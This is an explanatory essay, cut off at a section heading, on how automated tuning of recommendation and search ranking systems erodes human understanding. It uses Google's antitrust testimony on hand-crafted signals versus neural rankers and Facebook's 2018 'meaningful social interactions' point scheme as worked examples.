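# Automated tuning of recommendation and ranking systems and the loss of human understanding

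## How ranking systems are tuned, and what it means to understand one

A ranking system is software that scores candidate items, such as posts, videos, web pages or adverts, and decides which of them a user sees and in what order. Ranking systems produce Google's search results, the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X, YouTube's suggestions and the adverts that run beside all of these. Every ranking system has many adjustable parts, from numerical settings to the design of its statistical models. Engineers once chose nearly all of them by hand, but they increasingly use automated tuning, in which a program tries out settings, formulas or whole designs and keeps those with the best measured results. Engineers usually have a reason for a setting they pick themselves, but when a program picks it, the people responsible for the system may know only that it scored best, and be unable to explain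 further why the system behaves as it does.

Platforms rank posts because nobody can read everything. By 2016, before Instagram began to rank its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in it, according to a company figure cited in Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Facebook (2021) described the task of its News Feed as ranking posts individually for more than 2 billion people. The company expected that without machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, promotional posts and posts from acquaintances who post often would bury those from close friends.

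### How a feed is made

When someone opens a social media app, the ranking system first gathers candidate posts. Scoring every post on the platform would take far too long, so a fast, rough procedure cuts the pool to a few hundred, in Narayanan's general description. X, formerly Twitter, starts with a few thousand. It released a large part of its ranking code in August 2026, and the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a single request through that code. Some candidates come from accounts the viewer follows, and others come from a search for posts that look promising for that viewer. The system keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that a later check removes.

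For each candidate, a model then predicts how likely the viewer is to take various actions. It uses signals, which are measured quantities about an item, a user or a query. Narayanan summarises the logic as predicting a user's engagement from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Past behaviour matters most. He estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, covering likes, replies, blocks and reports, and also estimates how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at it.

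The system needs a single number to sort by, so it combines the predictions in a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σ w(a) × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and the sum runs over every action a that the system predicts. P is the predicted probability that the user takes action a on the item, and w(a) is the action's weight, the multiplier that sets how much it contributes. In an example with two posts, three actions and invented numbers, a like has weight 1, a comment 15 and a reshare 30.

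| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score, comment weight 15 | Score, comment weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.31. Post B is less likely to please people but three times as likely to draw a comment, so it scores 0.04 + 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.52 and ranks first. If the comment weight is cut to 4, the scores become 0.20 for A and 0.19 for B, and A ranks first. The order flips at a comment weight of 4.5. Someone who moves the weight past 4.5 reorders every similar pair of posts, for every user, without looking at any of the posts.

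Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, which readers of published weights often miss. X's file gives a like 0.5, a reply 5 and a report a penalty of 234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received, so dividing 234 by 0.5 does not show that one report cancels 468 likes, as people concluded. The probability that a viewer will report a post is usually tiny, so the weight has to be large to make any difference. Because a weight depends on both how much the company cares about an action and how rare the action is, even a complete table of weights does not directly show what the platform values.

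After calculating the sum, X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 so that one busy account does not fill the screen. Separate rules drop some posts or put them behind a warning. The software adds adverts last, and may move ordinary posts so that the adverts sit next to suitable ones.

### Measuring whether a change is an improvement

The formula doesn't determine whether a comment should have a weight of 15 or 4. Platforms choose between such values with an A/B test, a live experiment that gives a changed system to randomly selected users and compares them with the rest. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the change.

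A north-star metric is the slow, top-level measure by which an organisation judges a change, such as long-term use or satisfaction. Teams use it to align priorities, assess progress and decide what to launch, according to *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023). Many experiments fail to shift it by a statistically significant amount, which *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) attributes partly to the metric's low sensitivity. Even changes that companies count as successes have small effects. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of improvements at YouTube, each of which moved the YouTube-wide metric by less than 0.1 per cent.

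Engineers therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are quickly measured stand-ins for what the organisation wants. The YouTube team, for example, uses the correlation between a model's predictions and whether people went on to watch a video for a long time. A good proxy responds quickly and also predicts the long-term result, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* reports that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less well it detected changes in the long-term result.

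Choosing the proxy has also become a statistical exercise. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives a procedure for building proxies from a company's past A/B tests and tries it on 307 real tests from an industrial recommendation engine. Under its criterion, a good proxy is one whose observed value closely tracks the true long-term effect, which nobody can observe directly. The best proxy varies between experiments, depending on how noisy each is. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), from Netflix, proposes combining the proxy with the north star, the outcome the company wants to improve. The north star gets more weight as the experiment's power to detect real effects grows, and the proxy gets more as its quality improves. Chou also concludes that experimenters with better proxies should run more and smaller experiments. This is statistically sound,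 and it means that a company makes more decisions, each on less direct evidence about the outcome it wants.

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. It limits the damage an automated search can do when it optimizes a single objective, but only damage that somebody thought to measure. The system at YouTube, for example, includes an instruction that a certain metric may rise by no more than 1%.

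A/B tests miss some effects, and better statistics will not fix this. Some effects take a long time to appear. Facebook found that showing people more notifications raised their engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. A platform can catch such a reversal if it runs the test long enough, but it makes too many changes each year to run more than a few tests of that length. Harms to society are harder to detect because A/B tests assume that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. Narayanan argues that if a new feed damages public debate, it affects users in both groups, so comparing the groups does not reveal the harm. He calls this kind of harm impossible to measure by experiment, even in theory.

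### From hand-set weights to agents

Wang and colleagues write the engineer's task as two nested problems, and their notation helps in seeing what automation takes over. Let Φ stand for the configuration of the system, meaning its settings, its model design and its definition of success. The inner problem is to train a model under a given Φ, which a computer does by minimising error on past data; call the trained model θ*(Φ). The outer problem is to find the best configuration:

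Φ* = argmax M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M is the north-star metric, and G covers constraints such as the cost of training, which must stay under a limit C. Computers have solved the inner problem for as long as ranking has used machine learning, but people used to handle the outer problem.

In the simplest arrangement, people set the weights. Facebook's feed in 2010 used a formula called EdgeRank, which multiplied a score for the user's closeness to the poster by a weight for the type of item, and favoured newer items. Engineers wrote the closeness formula and chose the type weights, rating photos above text because they expected photos to be more engaging. They could be wrong about that, but a colleague could ask them why they had chosen those weights.

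Automated tuning in its basic form keeps the formula fixed and uses a program to find the numbers in it. Engineers decide which settings may vary, within what range, and which metric to judge the results by. The program then tries values, measures the results and uses them to pick the next values to try. A common method is Bayesian optimisation, which picks them using a statistical model of the trials so far. Engineers who use it know the range searched and which values scored best. Wang and colleagues object that such methods cannot leave the search space that people define and offer no way to interpret why a configuration succeeds or fails.

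A ranking system can also learn its reward function, the formula that defines which outcomes count as success and by how much. YouTube's engineers cite a method named the Learned Ranking Function, which gives the reward function adjustable parameters. The system then learns the trade-off between conflicting objectives, so nobody has to decide, for example, that a comment is worth fifteen likes.

Most recently, companies have begun to use agents, which are language models that plan a series of steps, such as writing code and launching tests, and carry them out with tools. YouTube's agents read the production code, redesign parts of the ranking model and write new reward logic. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the experiment's metrics at the end.

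Older arrangements remain in use alongside newer ones. In August 2026, X still stored its weights as constants in a configuration file, although a large neural network produced the probabilities they multiplied. A constant in a file also doesn't show whether an engineer argued for it over several meetings or a search program returned it overnight.

### Four kinds of understanding

To say that somebody understands a ranking system can mean several things, and four of them matter for oversight:

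- explaining a result: why this item is in this place for this user;
- explaining the objective: what the system rewards, and by how much;
- explaining a change: why a new version did better than the old one;
- explaining the effects: what the system does to the people who use it and to those who publish on it.

Having one of these does not bring the others. In the example above, the objective is completely known and anyone can check the arithmetic that puts post B on top, but the arithmetic doesn't show what happens when millions of people see more posts like B, or when authors notice that provoking comments helps their posts rank higher. Narayanan thinks the formulas are easy to understand but that engineers have very little control over their effects. He treats social media as a complex system in the technical sense, meaning that its behaviour arises unpredictably from that of its parts,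 as when a new road slows traffic across a whole network. Platform designers, users and creators keep adapting to one another, and he thinks researchers are far from being able to observe and explain the resulting feedback loops.

An A/B test can show that the group with the new version watched more or came back more often, but not why. If the new version contained five changes, the test alone cannot show how much each contributed, and the effect of even a single change usually has several possible explanations. The notification result has the same limit, because Facebook learned the direction of the effect over a year but could not determine from the numbers alone whether people had grown annoyed, grown bored, or switched the notifications off.

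Companies can explain individual recommendations without explaining the objective behind them. Netflix and Spotify label their suggestions with reasons, and have found that the reasons make the suggestions more persuasive. A label such as "feel-good comedy dramas" may describe a film accurately, but the viewer can't learn from it what the company was trying to maximise when it chose that film.

### Why complexity defeats explanation

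Even an investigator with every one of a company's files and logs would have trouble explaining its ranking system, starting with the inputs. Learned features have no names or meanings, unlike hand-engineered features, which are inputs that a person defined and coded, such as the age of a post.

Narayanan illustrates this with matrix factorisation, the technique that came to dominate a million-dollar contest Netflix opened in 2006 to improve its film recommendations. It starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each video, and past ratings in the cells, most of which are empty. The algorithm looks for a limited number of attributes such that combining each video's share of them with each user's taste for them roughly reproduces the known ratings. It can then use these attributes to predict the missing ratings. In a toy example, the attributes might correspond to "funny"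 and "informative", but the algorithm only numbers them. A real system has hundreds or thousands of attributes, so it could recommend a video because the viewer and the video both score highly on attribute 212, without anyone knowing what that attribute represents.

Unnamed attributes can also coincide with sensitive ones. Some Black subscribers complained that Netflix was showing them film thumbnails of minor Black characters, and Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Both could be right, because an algorithm can reconstruct something close to race from viewing history without anyone intending it. Newer systems rely even less on attributes defined by people. In the documentation for its 2026 code, X states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and instead relies on a neural network that processes each user's engagement history.

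The parts of a ranking system also depend on each other. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), a group of Google engineers, gave the classic account of this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that working quickly now creates later. They argue that machine learning creates technical debt that is hard to see because it lies in the system as a whole rather than in any line of code. They named the central problem CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model uses features x₁ to xₙ and the distribution of x₁ shifts, the importance the model gives to all the others may shift as well. The same can happen when engineers add or remove a feature, or change a learning setting or the selection of training data.

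In the example of the invented posts, suppose the comment model has been overestimating, and its team fixes it so that every comment probability falls to a quarter of its previous value. The weights stay at 1, 15 and 30. Post A now scores 0.10 + 0.0375 + 0.06, or about 0.20, and post B scores 0.04 + 0.1125 + 0.03, or about 0.18. A now ranks above B, just as if somebody had cut the comment weight, because of a correct repair by people who may never have seen the ranking formula. Sculley and colleagues warn of this situation, in which silently correcting a badly calibrated signal disrupts a model that has adapted to it. They add that other teams often use a model's output without telling its owners, and that engineers stack small correction models on top of one another until improving any single part makes the whole system worse.

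The last difficulty is that ranking systems learn from data they helped to produce. People can click only on what they see, which was determined by the old version of the system. They also pay more attention to the top of the feed, so a click on the first post reflects both the post and its position. Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct feedback loops, in which a model influences its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems affect each other through their effects on the world. In their example of a hidden loop, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, so improving either changes how users click on both. Feedback loops lead to what they call analysis debt, the difficulty of predicting what a model will do before its release.

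*Hidden Technical Debt* argues from engineering experience and does not measure how often these problems occur. It also describes remedies. Teams can freeze a copy of a signal so that it does not change, remove features one at a time to see which matter, show some items at random to obtain cleaner data, and keep some data free of a model's influence. These all take time or reduce performance, so a team under deadline pressure has reasons to put them off. Much of the lack of understanding in working systems therefore comes from these trade-offs, and a company could reduce it somewhat by accepting slower work or lower performance.

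### Secrecy and incomprehension

Outsiders often fail to understand a ranking system simply because its owner will not show it to them. Narayanan considers companies' silence about the details a real problem, but a separate one from whether the details are hard to understand, and he says "they aren't". He compares recommendation algorithms to cars and smartphones, whose workings people understand well enough although many particulars are proprietary. This is a fair objection to calling the systems black boxes without saying more. It applies best to the objective, which is often a short formula, and less well to the system's effects, which by his own account engineers understand poorly.

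A rough way to tell secrecy from a lack of understanding is to ask whether a competent employee with full access could answer the question. If they could, a duty to disclose would remove the obstacle. Otherwise, disclosure only lets more people examine a system that nobody can explain.

*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's CSMaP, found that Twitter's 2023 release included code but omitted or abstracted key parameters, feature sets and the trained models' internal numbers. Twitter needed these to run its feed, so it chose to withhold them. In August 2026 X published the parameters that weight different signals, according to a TechCrunch article carried by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Those parameters are no longer secret, but published weights go out of date quickly. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's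 *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that platforms adjust their weights often, and that Twitter had already changed its weights file once since the 2023 release.

A published weight does not explain the probability it multiplies. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an expert comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, in part because the role of X's AI model Grok in setting the feed's priorities was uncertain. If the preferences are inside a trained network, they are encoded in its millions of internal numbers, so a reader of the code could not find them written as rules.

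Outsiders often cannot tell which condition applies. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two studies that major platform companies had published on the effects of their own algorithms. The companies may have found more answers without publishing them, or they may never have found them.

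## Google web search: signals kept simple enough to repair

Google could have let software learn its search formula years before it did. The blog post *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) relays an account from Peter Norvig, a senior researcher at the company, by way of a post by Anand Rajaraman. At the time, Google's software found the pages containing a user's keywords and ranked them with a proprietary, hand-tuned formula that combined about 200 signals. The task was well suited to machine learning because there were few inputs and Google had plenty of examples to learn from, in its records of searches and in the judgements of the raters it employs to score results. Google's best learned model matched the hand-tuned formula on the company's own quality metrics and sometimes beat it, but Google kept using the hand-tuned formula.

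Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, since the experts who had created the formula believed they could do better than a learned model. The other was a fear that a learned model would make catastrophic errors on searches very unlike those in its training data. Average scores barely reflect such errors. If one search in 10,000 is unfamiliar and a model fails completely on all of them, its average on a 100-point scale falls by at most 0.01. The engineers believed their own formula was less prone to these failures, although the account includes no test of that belief.

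Pandu Nayak, who leads Google's search quality team, described a similar attitude when he testified in October 2023 in the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), he called it a philosophical position that engineers must understand in detail how their systems work. He said that things "reliably" went wrong, and that engineers then wanted to find the cause and fix it. Google later let software learn some of the numbers in its ranking functions, but kept functions that people could follow. In 2015 it began to use machine learning much more.

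### How engineers build a signal

Ten years after that change, almost every ranking signal was still hand-crafted, according to Hyung-Jin Kim, the engineer who founded Google's page quality team. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of notes that became an exhibit in the same case, records his reason, which was that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". The exceptions he named were RankBrain and DeepRank, which are neural networks.

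Kim's three fundamental signals are anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks. The click signal historically measured how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the search results. A raw number of seconds is a poor score, because the difference between 10 seconds and 60 matters a great deal and the difference between four minutes and five hardly at all. Engineers therefore pass the number through a curve, often an S-shaped one called a sigmoid:

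s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

x is the measured quantity, t is the threshold at which the score reaches one half, and k sets how steeply the curve rises there. With invented values of t = 30 seconds and k = 0.1, a stay of 10 seconds scores 0.12, 30 seconds scores 0.50, and 60 seconds scores 0.95, after which the curve is almost flat.

In the extreme case, Kim said, an engineer looks at the data and picks the midpoint by hand. For most signals, Google uses page content, clicks and raters' labels to run a regression, which finds the curve that best fits the data. In a "hand-crafted" signal, then, people decide what to measure and what shape the curve may take, but software often sets the numbers. This is a narrow form of automated tuning, with only a few numbers to find, and an engineer can explain what each one means. For example, if searches for exchange rates go badly because a good page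 answers them in eight seconds and so scores only 0.10, an engineer can see why and lower t for such searches.

Nayak explained how the pieces combine in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google has over 100 raw signals and groups them into top-level signals, such as one for the quality of a page. Each top-level signal S is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals r₁ to rₙ:

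S = a₁ log r₁ + a₂ log r₂ + … + aₙ log rₙ

With logarithms, a rise from 10 links to 100 counts for as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, so an enormous value in one signal cannot easily outweigh the others. Because the formula is a sum, anyone can see what each raw signal contributed without knowing the rest. Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, which means that raising a signal always moves a page's ranking in the same direction. In a neural network, by contrast, more links might help a page in one context and harm it in another.

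### Finding the fault

During the call, Nayak searched for "james allan umass", the name and university of the expert he was briefing, and opened Google's internal debugging window. It showed how the software had expanded the query, for example by reading "umass" as University of Massachusetts and allowing for the spelling "Allen". A table below listed the ten results, with each one's score on every top-level signal and a total called Final IR, for information retrieval. Engineers can compare any two results signal by signal.

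An example with invented numbers shows what such a comparison makes possible. It uses three raw signals, weights of 1 and base-10 logarithms. Page A comes from a site that mass-produces articles, and page B from a specialist.

| Signal | Page A | Page B | Points for A | Points for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the query's words | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Links from other pages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
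| Quality | 10 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.3 |

Page A wins only because of its links. An engineer who suspects that the site manufactured them could stop counting links beyond 1,000. Page A would then fall to 6.0, and page B would lead by 0.7. Even before running a test, the engineer knows that only pages with more than 1,000 links will lose points and that no page will gain any. Some of these pages will belong to honest, popular sites, so the engineer might instead look for a signal that distinguishes those sites from ones that manufacture links.

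Google faced this problem with content farms, which paid students 50 cents an article, by Kim's account, and published thousands of articles on each topic. One of Google's signals was based partly on how many other pages linked to a page, and advertisers exploited it by building large sites of useless text. Google's engineers added new signals for quality in response. In another example, from Nayak, the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was reportedly a page by a Holocaust denier, and Google changed its ranking to put reliable pages first.

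A readable signal can still be wrong. An early one compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. It did not account for the effect of position, so it reinforced Google's existing order until a Google engineer corrected the calculation. Sculley and colleagues warned of this kind of direct feedback loop. It was possible to find the flaw because the signal had a definition that people could question.

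Kim contrasted this with Microsoft, which he said builds very complex systems by machine learning, so its engineers struggle to know where to make repairs. He called Google's approach a big advantage over Bing, Microsoft's search engine. This is a competitor's opinion, and Nayak testified in 2023 that people who had not worked on a rival's system would probably not know its details. Nayak put Google three to four points ahead of Bing on Google's own 100-point quality scale, but he also said that Google's index was more complete, and a page missing from the index cannot appear in the results. The gap therefore doesn't show that readable signals make a search engine better, though it does suggest that they need not make it worse.

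### What counts as broken

Engineers need a standard for judging a ranking before they can repair it. Google's main one is an information satisfaction score, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on ratings from about 16,000 people worldwide. The raters follow a 160-page public guideline for judging whether results are relevant and come from reliable sources. Nayak called the guideline the product specification for search. To give a sense of the scale, he said that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

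Google relies on raters partly because clicks can be a misleading measure of quality. Nayak testified that when engineers slightly improve the quality of pages, the results of live experiments tend to look worse, because users miss the clickbait that has moved down. A program that tuned the system for clicks would undo the improvement. In 2025 he added that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, which are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for what helps users.

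Raters are also a proxy for actual users. According to a Google presentation that Nayak discussed in his afternoon testimony (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023), users may have years of experience with a topic that a rater has a few minutes to grasp. Nayak accepted that a high IS score might not mean quality for actual users, but he thought it usually did, because people in Google's studies searched more when the score improved, even though they didn't notice any change.

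Google also uses this standard to choose which hand-crafted ideas to keep. An engineer can test an idea on a stored set of perhaps 15,000 queries, most of whose results raters have already judged, with little or no approval. One bar on a chart shown at the trial represented 616,386 such experiments. With that many attempts, some changes will score well for reasons their inventors did not foresee. The people who approve launches provide a check that purely automatic tuning lacks, because they weigh the complexity a change would add as well as its scores and the computing power it would need.

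### RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank

Keeping formulas understandable had limited search quality, which became clear once Google relaxed its rule. Nayak called RankBrain, launched in 2015, the biggest single improvement to search quality he could remember. It uses the text of a query and a page to score how relevant the page is. Google trains it on past queries and clicks, then adjusts it with raters' scores. The network represents words as embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. This captures relations between words that no engineer could write out for a whole language. If the network has learned that a page suits one query, it will also score the page highly when a synonym replaces a word in that query, even if nobody has searched for the new wording before.

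RankBrain treats a text as an unordered bag of words, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". DeepRank removes that limit by using BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, which represents each word according to the words around it. For the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", Google used to return a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it returned one about whether a friend or relative can collect a patient's prescription. Nayak called DeepRank the largest improvement since RankBrain.

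RankEmbed places queries and pages in one shared space of embeddings and looks for pages near the query. Its score is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

This is a sum, like the formula for Google's top-level signals, and an engineer could print what each entry contributed. But a simple formula makes a ranking readable only when its terms also mean something. These entries have no names, like attribute 212 in the film recommender of the previous section, so the printout would not explain the ranking.

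In court, a lawyer asked Nayak whether DeepRank understood language or had knowledge of the world. Nayak was confident that it had learned something of both, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to give a crisp statement about it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Engineer Cites Complexities Around AI Algorithms Explaining Themselves* (2017) reports that Paul Haahr, another senior ranking engineer, said the problems of explaining AI were coming up at work every day.

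Google limited the networks' influence by keeping a ranking function that its engineers understood and feeding the networks' outputs into it as additional signals, which other signals, such as page quality, can outweigh. RankBrain adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results, in part because it is expensive to run. According to a 2019 Google presentation, the company was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning (machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks), because it was "still a black box". The presentation also referred to "various protections to limit model". Nayak agreed with the decision. He thought it risky for any company to let such a system handle ranking from end to end, because the ranking then becomes very hard to control.

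Containing DeepRank lets engineers keep part of the control they had before, though Nayak claimed only "a modicum" of it. The debugging window can show them that DeepRank's score put a page on top, and they can reduce that score's influence. But they can't correct the error inside DeepRank that produced the score, the way they could fix a simpler signal by moving a threshold.

The networks most directly affect the most visible results. Kim's "almost every signal" refers to the number of signals, which is little guide to their influence. Dozens of hand-crafted signals may reduce tens of thousands of pages to a few hundred, before one network reorders the handful that people will read. The public versions of the exhibits do not give the weights needed to determine how much the networks influence the ranking.

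### Reading a learned model from inside

Google has also tried to make DeepRank easier to understand. Nayak said engineers could break its signals into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining these predicted signals with the traditional ones gave better results than before. Kim described a system called eDeepRank, which is meant to make signals from language models more transparent by splitting them into components, but said he did not know much about its details.

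Neither engineer explained the method, but the general idea is easy to write down. Let f(q, d) be DeepRank's score for query q and page d. Engineers look for components g₁ to gₘ, each of which behaves like a quantity they already know, such as how well the page matches the topic, so that

f(q, d) = b₁g₁(q, d) + … + bₘgₘ(q, d) + r(q, d)

The last term, r, is whatever the named components don't capture. If r is small, an engineer can say that DeepRank favoured a page mostly because it matched the topic. That kind of explanation is misleading when r is large, because the ranking then depended largely on other factors. Even if r is small on average, it could be large for rare searches, the kind that worried Google's engineers in 2008.

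Each component is also the output of a neural network. It may match the traditional signal on ordinary pages but differ from it on unusual ones. An engineer who sees that the topic component is too high still won't know why. Nayak's evidence that the combination improved results shows that the components are useful, but it does not measure how much of DeepRank's behaviour they explain.

Sparse autoencoders are a more general tool for the same purpose, and researchers use them on language models and recommenders alike. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite a network's internal numbers as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. If h stands for the internal numbers, the autoencoder computes

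z = max(0, Wh + c), and then ĥ = Vz

where W, c and V are numbers it learns, z is the long list and ĥ is its reconstruction of h. Training penalises the difference between h and ĥ and also penalises non-zero entries in z. Researchers then collect the items that produce the highest values of one entry. If nearly all of them are horror films, they label the entry "horror".

A label of this kind is a guess. Researchers can put ĥ back into the network in place of h and count how many recommendations change, which shows how much the autoencoder missed. To test the label itself, they can raise or lower the "horror" entry and see whether horror films move up or down the list. Both tests are needed because the autoencoder can reconstruct h accurately even if people have mislabeled its entries. A convincing claim that DeepRank is transparent would need results from both, and the notes of the two calls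 contain neither.

### How far the evidence reaches

Both sets of notes come from calls with an expert, James Allan, that Google's lawyers attended. At that stage, the question was what Google should have to share with its competitors, and the argument that sharing would help copiers appears repeatedly in the notes. Kim said that competitors with Google's data on queries and clicks could easily derive its curves and thresholds without doing any of the work. This argument is strongest if the signals took years of skilled labour and are simple enough to copy, and describing them as hand-crafted and transparent supports both points. Google had a similar interest in 2023, when, according to The Hindu, Nayak's testimony was part of the company's defence that the quality of its products explains their success.

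The central claim, that Google held back learned models for fear of losing control, has better support than these interested accounts. Norvig's remarks from 2008 and the 2019 presentation that described deep learning as a black box both support Nayak's account, and both predate the case the government filed in 2020. The claim that almost everything is hand-crafted rests on Kim's word.

Kim's description also seems to conflict with slides that the government used in the case, in which Google (2023) described learning from logs, its records of what users search for and click, as "the main mechanism behind ranking". Both descriptions can be true, because a regression on click data produces a signal that is hand-crafted in Kim's sense and learned from logs. But they leave different impressions of how much Google's engineers understand. An engineer may know the exact curve that turns clicks into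 a score without knowing what the clicks meant. In an example from the slides, a user clicks on three results. All three were probably bad, because the query was hard, and the challenge is to work out which was the most promising.

A hundred readable signals may also be too many to follow together. Any two signals can overlap or conflict, and 100 signals make 4,950 pairs. The sums keep these interactions out of the formula, but many signals draw on the same clicks, so changing one can still shift the others by changing what users click. The debugging window shows why one page ranks above another today, but engineers can't use it to predict how the system will settle after a change or how website owners will respond. Kim's unfamiliarity with eDeepRank suggests that the understanding may also be spread across many specialists, none of whom could explain the whole system.

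A learned model is hard to judge by its average performance, as the accounts of RankEmbed show. In 2023 Nayak testified that it particularly helped with long-tail queries, the rare and specific searches that give Google few clicks to learn from. According to the notes from 2025, it does well on common queries but can perform poorly on tail queries. Both accounts could be true if RankEmbed improved rare searches as a group but still failed badly on some of them.

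Nayak's notes also suggest that Google's compromise may not last. In January 2025 he said that Google was rethinking its search stack from the ground up to give language models a more prominent role, and was considering how they might change retrieval, ranking and the display of results. He named computing time as one constraint but gave no design or date. Google was already using language models well beyond the ranking formula. One called MUM had contributed to some 90 launches across search within about a year. Google was also using a product called FastSearch to supply its Gemini app with information for its answers, which Nayak cited as proof of RankEmbed's quality.

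Kim and Nayak described Google's design as of early 2025, and the company may have replaced parts of it since. If a language model took over retrieval and ranking, engineers would lose the list of signals that lets them compare two pages and find the signal responsible for their order. They could still measure whether raters preferred the new results.

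## Facebook's and Instagram's feeds: known formulas with unplanned effects

In January 2018, Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a short points formula. Its staff had chosen every number in the formula, so they could explain what the feed rewarded at least as well as Google's engineers could explain a search signal. But they could not predict how the formula would affect the people who read and wrote the posts.

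Three separate things went wrong between 2018 and 2022. Some of the formula's point values rewarded the wrong posts, publishers and political parties changed their material to collect more points, and a software fault stopped Facebook from demoting posts that should have ranked lower under its own rules. Someone who read the formula could have found a badly chosen point value, but could not have found the software fault or predicted how publishers and parties would respond once they learned what the formula rewarded.

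### Setting the points

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and the company designed a remedy without knowing the cause. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), an investigation based on internal company documents, quotes a data scientist who wrote that teams had studied the decline and "never really figured out why". The teams' best guess was that video and other professional content had played a part.

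Facebook publicly said the change was for people's well-being. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced that the feed would favour posts that spark conversations and put friends and family ahead of public content. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Staff also discussed a commercial motive, the fear that people who had stopped commenting and posting would eventually leave.

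The team had just over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each. A comment's value thus depended partly on how well comments kept people posting. The result was a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI:

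| Interaction | Points, first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for the RSVP, which they put at 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It measured success by the total and arranged the feed to maximize it.

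A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" would qualify. From a stranger, that comment would earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends if friends' interactions counted in full. The survey had found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the kind of interaction. But in these figures, the kind of interaction can change the score by a factor of 30, while replacing a friend with a stranger changes it by a factor of about three. Many of the people surveyed also didn't much value having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added could earn the maximum.

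Facebook tested three strengths of the scale on some of its users before the launch. A spokeswoman told Metz that the metric was based on a significant amount of research and was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society thought the research was limited, because the document describing it doesn't mention any questions about the content of the posts and comments.

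The change worked at first by the company's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, although people spent less time on Facebook. An internal note from November 2019 lists gains in most metrics, including time spent looking at News Feeds. The two accounts may differ because one concerns time on the whole platform and the other time on the feed. The results also varied by country. By April 2018 the metric was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

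Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many already said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

### The price of an angry face

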